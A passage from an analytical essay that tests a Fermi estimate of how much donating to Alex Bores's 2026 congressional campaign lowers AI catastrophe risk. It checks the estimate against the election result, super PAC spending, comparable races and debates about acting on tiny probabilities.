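|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the law | 20% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the law | 16% | 1.6% |

The law cuts the risk by a fifth in both futures, which lowers the average risk from 7.4% to 5.9%. But a well-calibrated forecaster should put the risk at 12.7% if the law passes and 3.6% if it fails. Legislators are more likely to pass the law when they are frightened, so its passage is a sign of the alarming future. Someone who treated the gap between these forecasts as the law's effect would conclude that a helpful law more than triples the risk.

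The bias can also make a law look more effective than it is. Competent governments may be more likely both to pass good AI laws and to handle everything else well. If so, some of the extra safety in futures with the law comes from the government's general competence.

Neyman's 5 points may have this flaw. Neyman defined the figure as the difference in the probability of catastrophe "depending on whether" the government's decisions are wise or unwise. A government that decides wisely about AI probably also has a better-informed public behind it and more cooperative companies, and some of the 5 points may be due to them. The 4% chance of a cabinet job is also a conditional forecast, because it assumes Bores has won a difficult primary. A candidate able to do that might have had, say, a 1.5% chance of the job without the seat, in which case the seat would add only 2.5 percentage points.

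Lee and colleagues tested AI models on both kinds of question. In a strategy game modeled on Civilization, they revealed one fact about a later stage of the game and asked for a new forecast of something else. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but they misjudged how far to move, so on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. In a simulated epidemic, the researchers asked how many people would catch the disease if a quarter, half or 90% of the population got a vaccine. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, but the researchers had told them that the vaccine cut the chance of infection per exposure by 95%, and no one can supply a comparable figure for the RAISE Act.

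In the simulations, the researchers could replay the same epidemic with and without the vaccine, but an estimator has only one history. An estimator who is asked "What is the risk if a frontier AI law exists in 2030?" can confuse the law's effect with the effects of whatever led to its passage. An estimator can avoid most of this confusion by asking instead, "The bill is on the governor's desk, and a coin toss decides whether it becomes law. What is the risk after heads, and after tails?" The two scenarios are identical until the toss, so earlier events can't explain a difference in risk between them.

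### The evidence for each factor

| Factor in Neyman's chain | Nearest evidence on forecasting | How close it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% chance of a narrow loss | Geopolitical tournaments; research on rare events | Fairly close. Good forecasters do well on elections, less surely on probabilities this small |
| $300 per extra vote | The exercise study and the nudge trials | Moderate. Both suggest that people expect too much from persuasion, which would make $300 too low |
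| × 2.5 for launch-day money | None | Campaign operatives' opinions are the only source |
| 10% discount for opponents' response | None | No study has scored forecasts of a super PAC's reaction |
| 5 points between wise and unwise government | The persuasion tournament | Same subject, but the two groups' medians differ eightfold, and nobody can score them |
| Congress's 10% share | None | It is hard to say what a correct answer would be |
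| 2% improvement from one member | The exercise study | Distant. Experts' forecasts were far too high and didn't pick out the best programs |
| × 2 for other routes to influence | Tetlock and colleagues' 25-year forecasts | Distant. Expertise helped on one of two topics, and the career probabilities are conditional |

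## Checking the estimates against election results

Alex Bores lost the June 2026 primary to Micah Lasher by 4,303 votes, or 4 percentage points. In the certified count of 107,890 votes, Lasher received 41,940 and Bores 37,637. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* reports that Jack Schlossberg finished third with 11%.

The vote count and federal spending records are enough to check several guesses in the election half of Neyman's chain. They can't be used to check the price of a vote or the extra value of early money, because both depend on how the race would have gone if Bores had had slightly less to spend.

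| Neyman's guess, October 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20% chance that Bores wins | He lost |
| 1.6% chance that he loses by fewer than 1,000 votes | He lost by 4,303 |
| About 90,000 votes in total | 107,890 |
| Lasher 35%, Bores 25%, Erik Bottcher 15%, others 25% | Lasher 39%, Bores 35%, Schlossberg 11%, others 15% |
| Bores probably beats the record of $683,000 on his first day | He raised $1.2 million in about a day |
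| 80% chance that the AI industry's super PAC opposes him even if he raises little | It opposed him |
| About $2 million from that super PAC if his fundraising draws it in | $8.2 million |
| No factor for super PACs that support him | About $18 million |
| $300 per extra vote | Unobservable; Neyman's April 2026 figure works out to $700 |
| Early money worth 2 to 2.5 times as much as late money | Unobservable |

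### How close it was

Turnout was a fifth higher than Neyman expected, which made each vote about a sixth less likely to decide the election. With the actual turnout, Neyman's model would have given a 1.3% chance of a near miss instead of 1.6%. That is a small error for a chain of estimates like this.

In the simpler of Neyman's two models, every margin from 0 to 30 points was equally likely, so a margin of 4 points is among the closest 13% of possible outcomes. In the other model, Bores's expected vote share was 25%, with about a one in five chance of 35% or more. Neyman underrated Bores, but the error was within the model's range of uncertainty. The main worry about the 1.6% estimate was that Bores might not be a serious contender, and he clearly was.

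### The money on both sides

Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that AI-linked super PACs spent $19 million to support Bores and $8 million to defeat him. Federal filings compiled by Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI, confirm most of that. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) shows $8.16 million against Bores from Think Big, a super PAC funded almost entirely by Leading the Future. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows $15.03 million for him from Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of an Anthropic-backed network that favors AI regulation. An earlier snapshot of the tracker shows that two smaller committees had spent another $2.5 million for him by June 4. These sums total $25.7 million, and later spending by the two smaller committees probably explains much of the difference from $27 million.

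Rogelberg adds that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave $10 million to help Lasher. Outside groups and donors therefore spent about $19 million on Bores's side and $18 million on the other. Because the two sides spent nearly the same amount, we can learn little from the result about whether this kind of money works. The super PACs couldn't tell either. In March, after they had spent $2.55 million, both sides gave reporters polls that they said proved their ads were working, but the polls disagreed sharply, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

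Neyman's chain included a discount for hostile spending but not for friendly spending, which was larger and mostly came very late. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) gives a running total of $3.9 million on June 10, which leaves about $11 million for the last two weeks. Someone who gave $3,500 in October to buy advertising could not have known that a super PAC would later buy thousands of times as much.

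The 10% discount for hostile spending is harder to judge. The $8.16 million suggests a discount of about 35%, compared with 40% for the $10 million that a Bores volunteer reported before the vote. But by April Neyman thought the attacks had raised Bores's chances by bringing him favorable press coverage. On that view, provoking the super PAC helped Bores, so the discount had the wrong sign.

### What Neyman changed in April

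Two months before the vote, Neyman raised the estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20% to 30% and cut the estimated number of votes a $3,500 gift would bring from 12 to 5. The gift's estimated effect on the chance of winning fell from about 0.04 percentage points to just over 0.01. The new post did not at first explain the drop. Neyman added a breakdown after a commenter worked out the old figure and asked about it.

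| Change between October and April | Factor | Effect of a $3,500 gift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Launch-day estimate | | 0.042 |
| The bonus for early money has expired | ÷ 2.5 | 0.017 |
| A very close finish looks more likely | × 1.5 | 0.025 |
| Extra money now buys fewer votes | ÷ 2.5 | 0.010 |

Neyman foresaw the expiry of the bonus. The October post had already valued money given in 2026 at 1/2.5 of launch-day money, and in December Neyman warned readers that gifts after the end of the year would be worth only a little more than half as much. The October post therefore implied a value of 0.017 for an April gift. Neyman's change of mind accounts only for the further drop of 40%, from 0.017 to about 0.010.

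That drop combines two errors, of 1.5 times and 2.5 times, which partly cancelled because they ran in opposite directions. Both have much the same cause. Leading the Future made Bores its top target in November, and the fight made the race closer and more expensive.

Neyman later judged the cost of a vote to be the worst guess. Five votes for $3,500 is $700 each, 2.3 times the October figure, and Neyman had said that an error of up to a factor of two would be no surprise. Neyman attributed the difference mainly to the campaign and outside groups having more money than expected, and partly to having lost some faith in campaign spending generally.

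In April, one percentage point cost about $350,000. The October estimate for launch-day money was $40,000 to $170,000, or $100,000 to $425,000 without the early bonus, so the April price falls within the adjusted range. If the policy half of the estimate is unchanged, the April price implies about $17 million per basis point, four times the October figure. Neyman still thought the gift was the best one available, partly because a win by Bores now looked more valuable.

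### A check against market prices

A month after Bores launched his campaign, one reader of the October post tried a different test using Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price implied a 10.5% chance that Bores would win the primary. Since Bores had raised $1.2 million at launch, the reader inferred a cost of about $120,000 per percentage point, which is within Neyman's range.

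The $120,000 per point seems to come from dividing $1.2 million by 10 points, which credits the money with Bores's entire chance of winning. The market price was already 8% before news of the fundraising, and counting only the rise from 8% to 10.5% gives $480,000 per point. The price also jumped to 44% on the news and fell to 6% a day later, so someone who measured the change at that point would conclude that the donations did harm. Only $48,000 worth of these contracts had been traded in a month. The reader called the estimate very rough and optimistic, and it can't be used to distinguish a good price per point from a bad one.

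### How little one loss proves

Suppose an optimist puts the chance that Bores loses by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%, as Neyman did, and a skeptic puts it at 0.5%. The optimist gave a 98.4% chance to everything else that could happen, and the skeptic gave it 99.5%. Bores lost by more than 1,000 votes, so the evidence favors the skeptic by

0.995 / 0.984 = 1.011

or about 1%. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the skeptic a 50.3% chance.

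The exact margin is more informative. In Neyman's simpler model, a loss by between 4,000 and 5,000 votes is as likely as a loss by fewer than 1,000. If the skeptic got to 0.5% by making every small margin about a third as likely, then the skeptic also gave the actual result about a third of the probability that the optimist did, and the evidence favors the optimist by about 3 to 1. But a skeptic who gave a low chance of a near miss because they confidently expected Bores to lose by about four points would have predicted the result better than Neyman.

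Scoring the chance of winning is no more helpful. On the Brier score, where lower is better, Kalshi's 10.5% in November scores 0.011, Neyman's 20% in October scores 0.04, and Neyman's 30% in April scores 0.09. Bores did much better than most people had expected in October, so Neyman's revision moved towards the truth about how strong Bores was, but it has the worst score because Bores still lost.

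None of these calculations tests whether a vote costs $300, because nobody knows how many votes Bores would have received without the donations. If votes cost $900 each, the donations bought a third as many.

### Carrick Flynn, 2022

Carrick Flynn ran on preventing pandemics in the primary for Oregon's 6th district and lost despite a huge funding advantage. Early in 2022, a close friend of his who led biosecurity grantmaking at Open Philanthropy asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to donate to his campaign.

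That post used a much shorter chain than Neyman's. The campaign wanted $1 million for the primary. The post estimated that raising it immediately would save Flynn more than 250 hours of phoning donors, and that spending those hours on the campaign instead would raise his chance of winning by more than 2 percentage points. It called this a conservative lower bound. These figures imply a cost of at most $500,000 per point, or at least a 1 in 50 million chance per dollar of changing the winner. The chain has no factor for the closeness of the race or the cost of a vote, so the whole estimate depends on how much 250 hours of a candidate's time can improve his chance of winning.

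Andrea Salinas won with about 38% of the vote, and Flynn came second of nine with about 19%. Just after the result, Stein-Perlman (2022) guessed in *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon* that a dollar had about a 1 in 500 million chance of changing the winner, a tenth of the friend's estimate. At that rate, each percentage point of that chance would cost $5 million.

Some of the gap comes from timing. Stein-Perlman was describing a race that already had a great deal of money in it, and said that a dollar would go further in races with less. By then a super PAC had spent $11 million on Flynn, which the friend had not expected when writing the post. Stein-Perlman's low figure was also off the cuff and written after Flynn lost. One commenter pointed out that the same analysis would have been more convincing and more useful before the vote.

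Flynn's loss doesn't show which estimate was better. Stein-Perlman thought individual members of the effective altruism community had given Flynn about $900,000. That would have raised his chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points at $500,000 per point, or by 0.18 at $5 million per point. A 19-point defeat is unsurprising either way. Flynn's campaign had raised just under $1 million by the end of April, so it nearly reached its target, but nobody can say how much the extra hours helped.

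Stein-Perlman complained that hardly anyone who recommended donating had first estimated the chance that a donation would change the result, and that readers had voted down some well-informed skeptical comments. Stein-Perlman did not think the donations had been a mistake, however. Guesses at Flynn's chance of winning had ranged from 5% to 50%, and several of the higher ones came from people with friends or partners in the campaign.

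Some of Flynn's supporters also misread a prediction market. Late in the race, PredictIt gave Flynn and Salinas about a 50% chance each, and these supporters argued that the election would be very close and that even a little help could decide it. But a price of 50% can also mean that one candidate will win easily and traders don't know which. There were few polls, and most voters hadn't chosen between the two. A chain of estimates has to include the chance of a near tie, and the chance of winning alone isn't enough to calculate it.

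In both the Flynn and Bores races, a super PAC that shared the small donors' cause later spent more than $10 million on their candidate, which the estimates had not accounted for. One early donor to Flynn wrote that the possibility had never crossed his mind and that he might not have given if he had known. Two races are a small sample, but a candidate who appeals to worried donors around the country is likely to appeal to rich ones too. Estimates for similar candidates should probably include the chance of such spending, and value ordinary donations at much less if it happens.

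### Scott Wiener, 2026

Neyman rated a launch-day gift to Scott Wiener at 75% as good as one to Bores, and Wiener won. When Wiener entered the race, nobody knew whether Nancy Pelosi would retire. Neyman put the chance that she would at 60%, and Wiener's chance of winning at 45% if she did and 10% if she didn't, which works out to about 30% overall.

Pelosi retired. Neyman had said that the estimate was sensitive to the 60%, and that if he had known for certain that she would retire, a gift to Wiener would have looked 97% as good as one to Bores. In California, all the candidates run in one primary and the top two go on to November. In June, Wiener got 41%, the city supervisor Connie Chan 30% and Saikat Chakrabarti 18%, according to Mission Local. Chakrabarti, whom Neyman had expected to be a formidable opponent, spent at least $8.8 million. In November, Wiener beat Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed,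 according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

Neyman's probabilities for the two candidates add up to an expected half a win, so one win and one loss is unsurprising. Wiener's win also doesn't show that giving to him was a good bet. He finished 23 points ahead of Chakrabarti in June, so late donations almost certainly made no difference to whether he reached the November ballot. Early donations may have deterred a stronger rival, but we can't tell from the vote count.

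### What many races could test

A longer record would show whether an estimator's probabilities are accurate. Suppose the optimist gives every race a 1.6% chance of a near miss and the skeptic gives every race a 0.5% chance. The chance of seeing no near misses in 100 races is 20% if the optimist is right and 61% if the skeptic is, so that result would favor the skeptic by 3 to 1. After 300 races without a near miss, the ratio would be 28 to 1. Comparing the actual margins with the predicted ones would take fewer races, because every race, not only the rare near miss, would then provide some evidence.

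An estimator could test Neyman's method without waiting for 300 new elections by applying it to past open primaries, using only what people knew eight months before each vote, and checking how often the predicted near misses happened. The estimator would have to work without knowing the results, which is difficult for famous races but easy for obscure ones.

Guesses about outside spending are also easy to check, because super PACs must report what they spend. Rogelberg counted 35 elections in 2026 in which AI groups had spent money by late June. It is much harder to tell from the groups' wins and losses whether the money worked. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the groups mostly back incumbents, who nearly always win.

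Measuring the effect of money on results would take far more races. Suppose donors chose half of a set of races at random and spent $300,000 on each, which Neyman expected to add roughly one point of margin. If final margins differ from forecasts with a standard deviation of ten points, the difference between the funded and unfunded averages has a standard error of 20/√n points, where n is the total number of races. For one point to be twice the standard error, n has to be 1,600. The donors would spend $240 million on the 800 funded races and would need several election cycles to find enough of them. Experiments that randomize voters within a race are a much cheaper way to estimate the cost per vote.

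The policy half of the chain hasn't been checked yet. Once Wiener takes office in January, donors can watch for some of the things Neyman predicted of a member who cares about AI safety, such as getting $1 billion for it into a spending bill. Neyman guessed that Wiener would put housing first unless AI became a much bigger public issue. Even if he gets the $1 billion, someone will still have to guess how much it lowers the risk of catastrophe.

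Neyman's fear that a defeat would do harm is slightly easier to check. In April, Neyman's contacts in Washington said that advisers were telling members of Congress to avoid pro-safety positions in case Leading the Future attacked them. When Axios asked the group to comment on Bores's loss, its co-founder did not claim credit for it. Rogelberg reports that Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores. Comparing how many members sponsor AI safety bills in this Congress and the next would give some evidence of whether the attacks frightened them, although rising public worry about AI would push the number up.

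## Deciding how much weight the result deserves

The primary result removed little of the uncertainty in Neyman's estimate, and donors will have to act on the next such estimate while it is just as uncertain. They can still work out whether the likely errors are large enough to change what they should do.

### How wrong the estimate would have to be

A break-even calculation finds the size of error that would reverse a decision. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Stop Adding Zeroes* gives a simple example. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours estimated that the average doctor adds about 4 years of healthy life annually by treating patients, and could add about 300 by giving away a tenth of a $150,000 salary. The first figure is hard to estimate, but it would have to be 75 times too low to reverse the comparison. Alexander couldn't find a believable way to raise it that far.

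Neyman's launch-day price was $4.25 million per basis point, and the commenter's yardstick was $100 million. The gift misses the yardstick only if the estimate is 100 / 4.25, or about 24 times, too optimistic. Treat the price as a median with a spread of 1.89, the figure for eight independent guesses that could each be off by a factor of three. Then

ln(100 / 4.25) / 1.89 = 3.16 / 1.89 = 1.67

The error has to be more than 1.67 standard deviations in the unfavorable direction, which happens about 5% of the time.

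Shrinkage raised the price to $33 million. It also narrows the spread to t × s / √(t² + s²). With the prior's spread t at 1.40 and the estimate's spread s at 1.89, that is 1.12, so

ln(100 / 33) / 1.12 = 1.11 / 1.12 = 0.99

and the chance of missing the yardstick rises to about 16%. The prior by itself gave a 50% chance, because its center is the yardstick, so reading Neyman's estimate should cut a donor's doubt from 50% to 16%. If the eight guesses have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the two results are 17% at face value and 36% after shrinkage.

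The choice of threshold matters even more. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* gives three besides the $100 million: an ambitious threshold of $5.4 million, a median of about $27 million for technical research on AI safety, and an upper limit of about $3 billion. The upper limit is based on a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and removes the whole risk, and the guide's author would reject anything more expensive.

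| Yardstick, per basis point | How many times too optimistic Neyman would have to be | Chance of missing it, at face value | Chance of missing it, after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.4 million | 1.3 | 45% | 95% |
| $27 million | 6 | 17% | 57% |
| $100 million | 24 | 5% | 16% |
| $3 billion | 700 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

The same method works on one factor at a time. The next table shows how bad each factor would have to be, with Neyman's other guesses unchanged, for the gift to cost exactly $100 million per basis point.

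| Factor | Neyman's guess | Break-even value | How plausible the break-even value is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes | 1.6% | 0.07% | Too low for a candidate with a 20% chance of winning, by Ord's argument |
| Cost of a vote | $300 | $7,100 | About three times Neyman's figure for a close general election |
| Wise versus unwise government | 5 points | 0.21 points | Plausible, since the median superforecaster's view implies about 0.08 |
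| Improvement in Congress from one member | 2% | 0.085% | Less than an equal share for one of 435 members, which is 0.11% |

Only an error in the 5 points could plausibly make the gift fall short of the yardstick by itself. But the gift would also fall short if Neyman had been 1.5 times too optimistic about each of the eight factors, because those errors would multiply to a factor of about 26 (1.5⁸).

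### Comparing two donations

Neyman rated a launch-day gift to Scott Wiener at 75% as good as one to Bores. Errors in the 5 points for wise government and the 10% for Congress cancel in that comparison. The remaining errors are in the closeness of each race, the cost of a vote and each candidate's influence in Congress, which makes three per candidate and six in all. If each guess could be off by a factor of three, the ratio has a spread of 0.668 × √6 = 1.64, and its 90% range is a factor of 15 either way. The ratio is more reliable when the author is generally too optimistic, because the optimism inflates both estimates. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3 that comes entirely from such optimism, the 90% range is a factor of about 10 either way for the ratio, compared with 240 for either price.

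Even a tenfold range is wide enough that a lead of 1 to 0.75 gives only about a 58% chance that Bores was the better choice, before any shrinkage. A tenfold lead would give 95%.

A comparison between Bores and technical research doesn't have this protection. The guide estimates the cost of technical research by dividing the pay of the whole AI safety community by the risk it has removed. It assumes 300 to 10,000 people working for 3 to 7 years at $70,000 to $150,000 a year, and a reduction in risk of 0.01% to 2%. The result ranges from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. SoGive, which commissioned the guide, added that the community may be smaller and may have removed more risk than the author assumed. Either would make research compare more favorably with Bores.

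A comparison with global health has no shared factors that cancel either, but the margin is far larger. A basis point of extinction risk is 800,000 lives at today's population, so saving lives at $5,000 each is equivalent to paying $4 billion per basis point. Even the median superforecaster's view implies a cost of $280 million per basis point, or $350 a life. A donor who still prefers malaria nets must either doubt the whole chain of estimates or refuse to let a very small probability decide the choice, and people have defended both positions.

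### What is worth looking up

A sensitivity analysis varies one factor across its plausible range, holds the others fixed and records how much the answer changes. Over the whole chain, the 2% for Bores's influence probably matters more than the cost of a vote, which mattered most in Dickens's version of the election half.

Before doing research, a donor should check whether any likely finding would change the decision. Suppose ten hours of reading showed that a vote costs $900 instead of $300, raising the price to about $13 million per basis point. That wouldn't matter to a donor using the $100 million yardstick, but it would to one choosing between Bores and another candidate.

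A donor can estimate what those hours are worth. Suppose the alternative reliably costs $100 million per basis point. After shrinkage, there is a 16% chance that the gift to Bores is worse than the alternative, and in those cases it does about 61% as much good on average. A donor who knew the truth would switch in those cases and gain the other 39%. Since 39% of 16% is about 6%, perfect knowledge is worth about 6% of the gift.

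- For one gift of $3,500, that is about $220.
- For the $1.2 million that Bores raised in about a day, it is about $74,000.

Ten hours of reading wouldn't bring perfect knowledge, but if they brought a tenth of its benefit, they would be worth $22 to one donor and $7,400 to all the donors together. It makes much more sense for one person to do the research and publish the result before anyone donates than for each donor to do it separately.

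Research is worth more when the choice is close. If the alternative costs $27 million per basis point, perfect knowledge is worth about 31% of the gift, or nearly $1,100 for a single donor. That calculation assumes the alternative's cost is known, which is a generous assumption because the guide's range for technical research spans a factor of 700.

### The career cost of a public donation

Neyman separately estimated the harm to a donor's career, starting from the chance that an administration would refuse jobs to people who had given to Democrats. The estimate expresses both the harm and the benefit of giving as percentages of the value of electing Bores. A launch-day gift of $7,000 was worth about 0.07%. Half of that money was for the general election, and donors would get it back if Bores lost the primary. Someone willing to give to Bores would probably give to similar candidates later,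 so Neyman tripled the figure to about 0.2% for the whole policy of giving.

The cost depends on two numbers that differ for each donor. One is p, the chance that the donor will want a government job. The other is r, the good the donor would do in that job as a fraction of the good Bores would do if elected. Neyman put the chance of an administration that discriminates at 50%. For technical researchers, the chance that a donation would then cost them the job was 20%, so

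cost = 50% × 20% × p × r = 10% × p × r

The loss equals the 0.2% benefit when p × r is 2%. Neyman used 40% instead of 20% for governance researchers, which halves the threshold to 1%.

A technical researcher with a 10% chance of wanting a government job (p), who would do 3% as much good there as Bores (r), has a p × r of 0.3% and should give. A governance researcher with a p of 50% and an r of 2% is exactly at the threshold. Small gifts are less worthwhile because the record is public whatever the amount. A technical researcher who gives $250 gets 1/28 of the benefit, so the threshold falls from 2% to 0.07%, and 0.3% is far too high.

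Measuring everything in units of Bores removes the 5 points and the 10% for Congress from the comparison, but the comparison still depends on how much influence he would have once there. If a seat for Bores is worth a fifth of what Neyman thought, and the researcher's value in government is unchanged, r is five times higher. The technical researcher's r rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, which is still under the threshold. The governance researcher's rises from 1% to 5%, which is over it, so the gift does harm.

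Neyman also counted the good that the $7,000 could do elsewhere as roughly zero. After shrinkage, the claimed tenfold advantage over AI safety charities falls to about 2.3 times. Subtracting the value of the next-best use cuts the benefit by over 40% and lowers the technical researcher's threshold to about 1.1%.

### Guessed numbers against no numbers

Many people object to these estimates because most of the inputs are invented. Alexander argues in Slate Star Codex's *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013) that the alternative to a guessed number is usually an intuition, which may be much worse. He mentions an experiment in which people were willing to spend about the same to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000.

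His main example is a medical puzzle. In the usual version, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women get a false alarm. If a woman tests positive, the chance that she has cancer is 0.8% / (0.8% + 9.5%), or 7.8%. Most doctors say about 80%. A doctor who has forgotten the 1% and guesses 3% will calculate 20%, which is 2.6 times too high but much closer than the intuitive answer of 80%.

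The argument carries over to political donations up to a point. Few people can intuitively tell a 1 in 5,000 chance from a 1 in 5 million chance, and multiplying out a chain of factors makes them choose one. But the doctor has two solid numbers and one guess, while all four factors in the policy half of Neyman's estimate are guesses. Alexander's test is whether inventing numbers leads to smaller errors than doing without them. Neyman's chain is much less certain to pass that test than the mammogram estimate, because its 90% range is a factor of 22 in either direction, or 240 if the errors are correlated.

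Alexander also accepted two points that commenters raised. People should label made-up numbers as made up, since a figure like 0.05 sounds as if it came from a manual, and doing a sensitivity analysis is better than not doing one. One commenter worried that requiring this analysis would discourage people from using numbers at all, and proposed being wary of surprising conclusions that rest on a probability below 1 in 10,000. Neyman's 1 in 5,000 for electing Bores is just above that threshold, but the effect of a single gift, 8 in 100 million, is far below it.

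Very low guesses need the same discipline as high ones, because a skeptic who keeps adding zeroes until a donation looks bad isn't estimating its effect. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews wrote that a $1,000 donation might cut the risk from AI by 10⁻¹⁷ or by only about 10⁻⁶⁶, and that nobody could tell which. Alexander replied that 10⁻⁶⁶ is less likely than one person being struck by a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb in quick succession, on the day of a tied presidential election, just after winning the lottery twice.

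### Acting on the expected value

The simplest rule is to donate wherever the expected effect per dollar is highest, however uncertain the estimate. Its defenders argue that ignoring an unlikely but very large benefit in practice means treating it as zero, which is also a guess and usually a bad one.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that someone who is 99% sure of a model in which little is at stake still can't conclude that the expected stakes are low. The remaining 1% may include a model whose stakes are high enough to dominate the average.

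Neyman's 5 points shows how this works. The median superforecaster's view implies about 0.076 points instead. A donor who is 97% confident in the superforecasters and 3% confident in Neyman should use the average:

0.97 × 0.076 + 0.03 × 5 = 0.22 points

That gives about $95 million per basis point, slightly below the $100 million yardstick. A donor can think Neyman is almost certainly wrong about the government's importance and still find the gift worthwhile.

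Chappell makes an important exception for cases where an equally credible model predicts harm instead of benefit. If the donor also sees a 3% chance that electing Bores would do as much harm as Neyman expects good, the two possibilities cancel out and the price rises to about $300 million. So the argument works only for someone who has considered how the action could backfire and concluded that this is less likely than the benefit.

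### Tiny probabilities and who has to argue

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this kind of reasoning lets people avoid justifying their probabilities. His blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* (Reflective Altruism, 2025) describes a pattern in which a critic says that a bold claim about the future lacks evidence, and a defender answers that it surely has at least a 1% chance, which is enough. But the defender also needs to support the 1%. Only one of the many competing stories about the future can be true, so most detailed stories must have a chance far below 1%.

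Thorstad adds that anyone can make this kind of argument. His mock example is a future in which a tyrant ties everyone up and makes them listen to Christmas carols forever. The stakes are enormous, but the sensible response is that nobody has given a reason to believe this will happen. Repeating the argument also shrinks the overall probability, since three uncertain claims at 1% each have only a one in a million chance of all being true.

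Chappell replied in the comments that he had been explaining how expected value works and hadn't argued for any particular probability. He also objected that Thorstad was treating his own starting beliefs as the default and making everyone else argue against them. Thorstad answered that his academic readers already understand uncertainty, and that the disputes worth having are about which probabilities the evidence supports. Both think a small probability should count if it is well enough supported, so they agree more than their tone suggests.

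Some philosophers would ignore any probability below a fixed cutoff. Reflective Altruism lists proposed cutoffs of about 1 in 100,000 from Condorcet, 1 in a million from Borel and 5 in 10 quadrillion from Bradley Monton. At Neyman's rate, a $3,500 gift to Bores would cut the risk by 8 in 100 million, which is below Condorcet's and Borel's cutoffs, but the whole $1.2 million from the launch would cut it by about 3 in 100,000, which is above both. Under such a cutoff, each donor should ignore an effect that the same donors should care about as a group. That is hard to defend, and it would also mean that most people shouldn't vote.

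Thorstad mainly criticizes arguments that count 10⁴⁰ or more future people. Neyman counts the 8 billion people alive now, so his estimate depends much less on multiplying a small probability by an enormous population. The 3% confidence that Chappell's argument requires also has some support, because one group of worried forecasters put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. Thorstad's demand for evidence is a bigger problem for the 2% improvement in Congress, which is supported by a few plausible stories about what one member might do.

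### One input among several

Karnofsky's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) takes a position between trusting the product of a Fermi estimate and ignoring it. Sequence thinking puts every consideration into one chain of reasoning and accepts the answer. Cluster thinking considers several angles, such as the chain, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits how much any shaky angle can count, however large the number it produces.

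He illustrates the difference with a charity that vaccinates children and one that researches space colonization. A sequence thinker cuts the space charity's estimate by 95% because it is speculative, then by 75% for doubts about the organization, 80% because experts prefer vaccines and 95% for its weaker track record. Those cuts leave one eight-thousandth of the original number, and the space charity still has the higher estimate. A cluster thinker counts the original estimate as one weak point in the space charity's favor and chooses the vaccines.

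The best argument for cluster thinking is that one missing or badly wrong factor can make a long chain fail completely, and the estimator can't adjust for a factor nobody has thought of. Karnofsky also compares the estimator to a drunk person with a clever argument for jumping off a roof, who should distrust the argument because they are drunk. Any discount they apply to it will come from the same impaired judgment.

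But cluster thinking is hard to explain and therefore hard to check, and its weights are as subjective as any estimate in a chain. It also favors whatever seems normal. Karnofsky admits he at first resisted several ideas he later considered very important, including some about global catastrophic risks, because he underestimated how much work had gone into them. He thinks the world needs more sequence thinking for finding ideas and exposing assumptions, but he prefers cluster thinking for the final choice among known options.

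Applied to Bores in October 2025, the chain strongly favored donating, but its estimate was unreliable. His record with the RAISE Act was more solid evidence in favor. Against donating were Flynn's defeat, experts' tendency to overestimate what interventions achieve, and, for some donors, the harm to their careers. A donor could reasonably have given on that evidence, but the case would have been almost as strong if the chain had found the donation 5 times better than the yardstick instead of 24.

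### Ten questions for someone else's estimate

| Question | Sign that the estimate has failed |
|---|---|
| Which catastrophe does the probability refer to, and by when? | One factor is about extinction and another is about any major disaster |
| What would have happened without the action? | The chain leaves out the rival candidate, the existing law or the other donors |
| Does each factor assume that the earlier steps have happened? | The author guessed the factors separately, or added a stage that another factor already covers |
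| Where records exist, did the author use them? | A chance of winning stands in for the chance of a near tie |
| How wide is each range, and could the errors lean the same way? | Every factor is a single number, or one enthusiast guessed them all and treated the errors as unrelated |
| Did the author average effect per dollar? | The author averaged prices, or most of the expected value comes from cases that couldn't happen |
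| Can the answer come out negative? | Every value in every range helps the cause |
| How many options and drafts did the author consider? | The winner appears alone, with no correction for having been picked |
| How large an error would change the decision? | Doubling one factor, or using another respectable yardstick, reverses it |
| What could the author observe that would count against the estimate? | The author would read both a win and a loss as confirmation |
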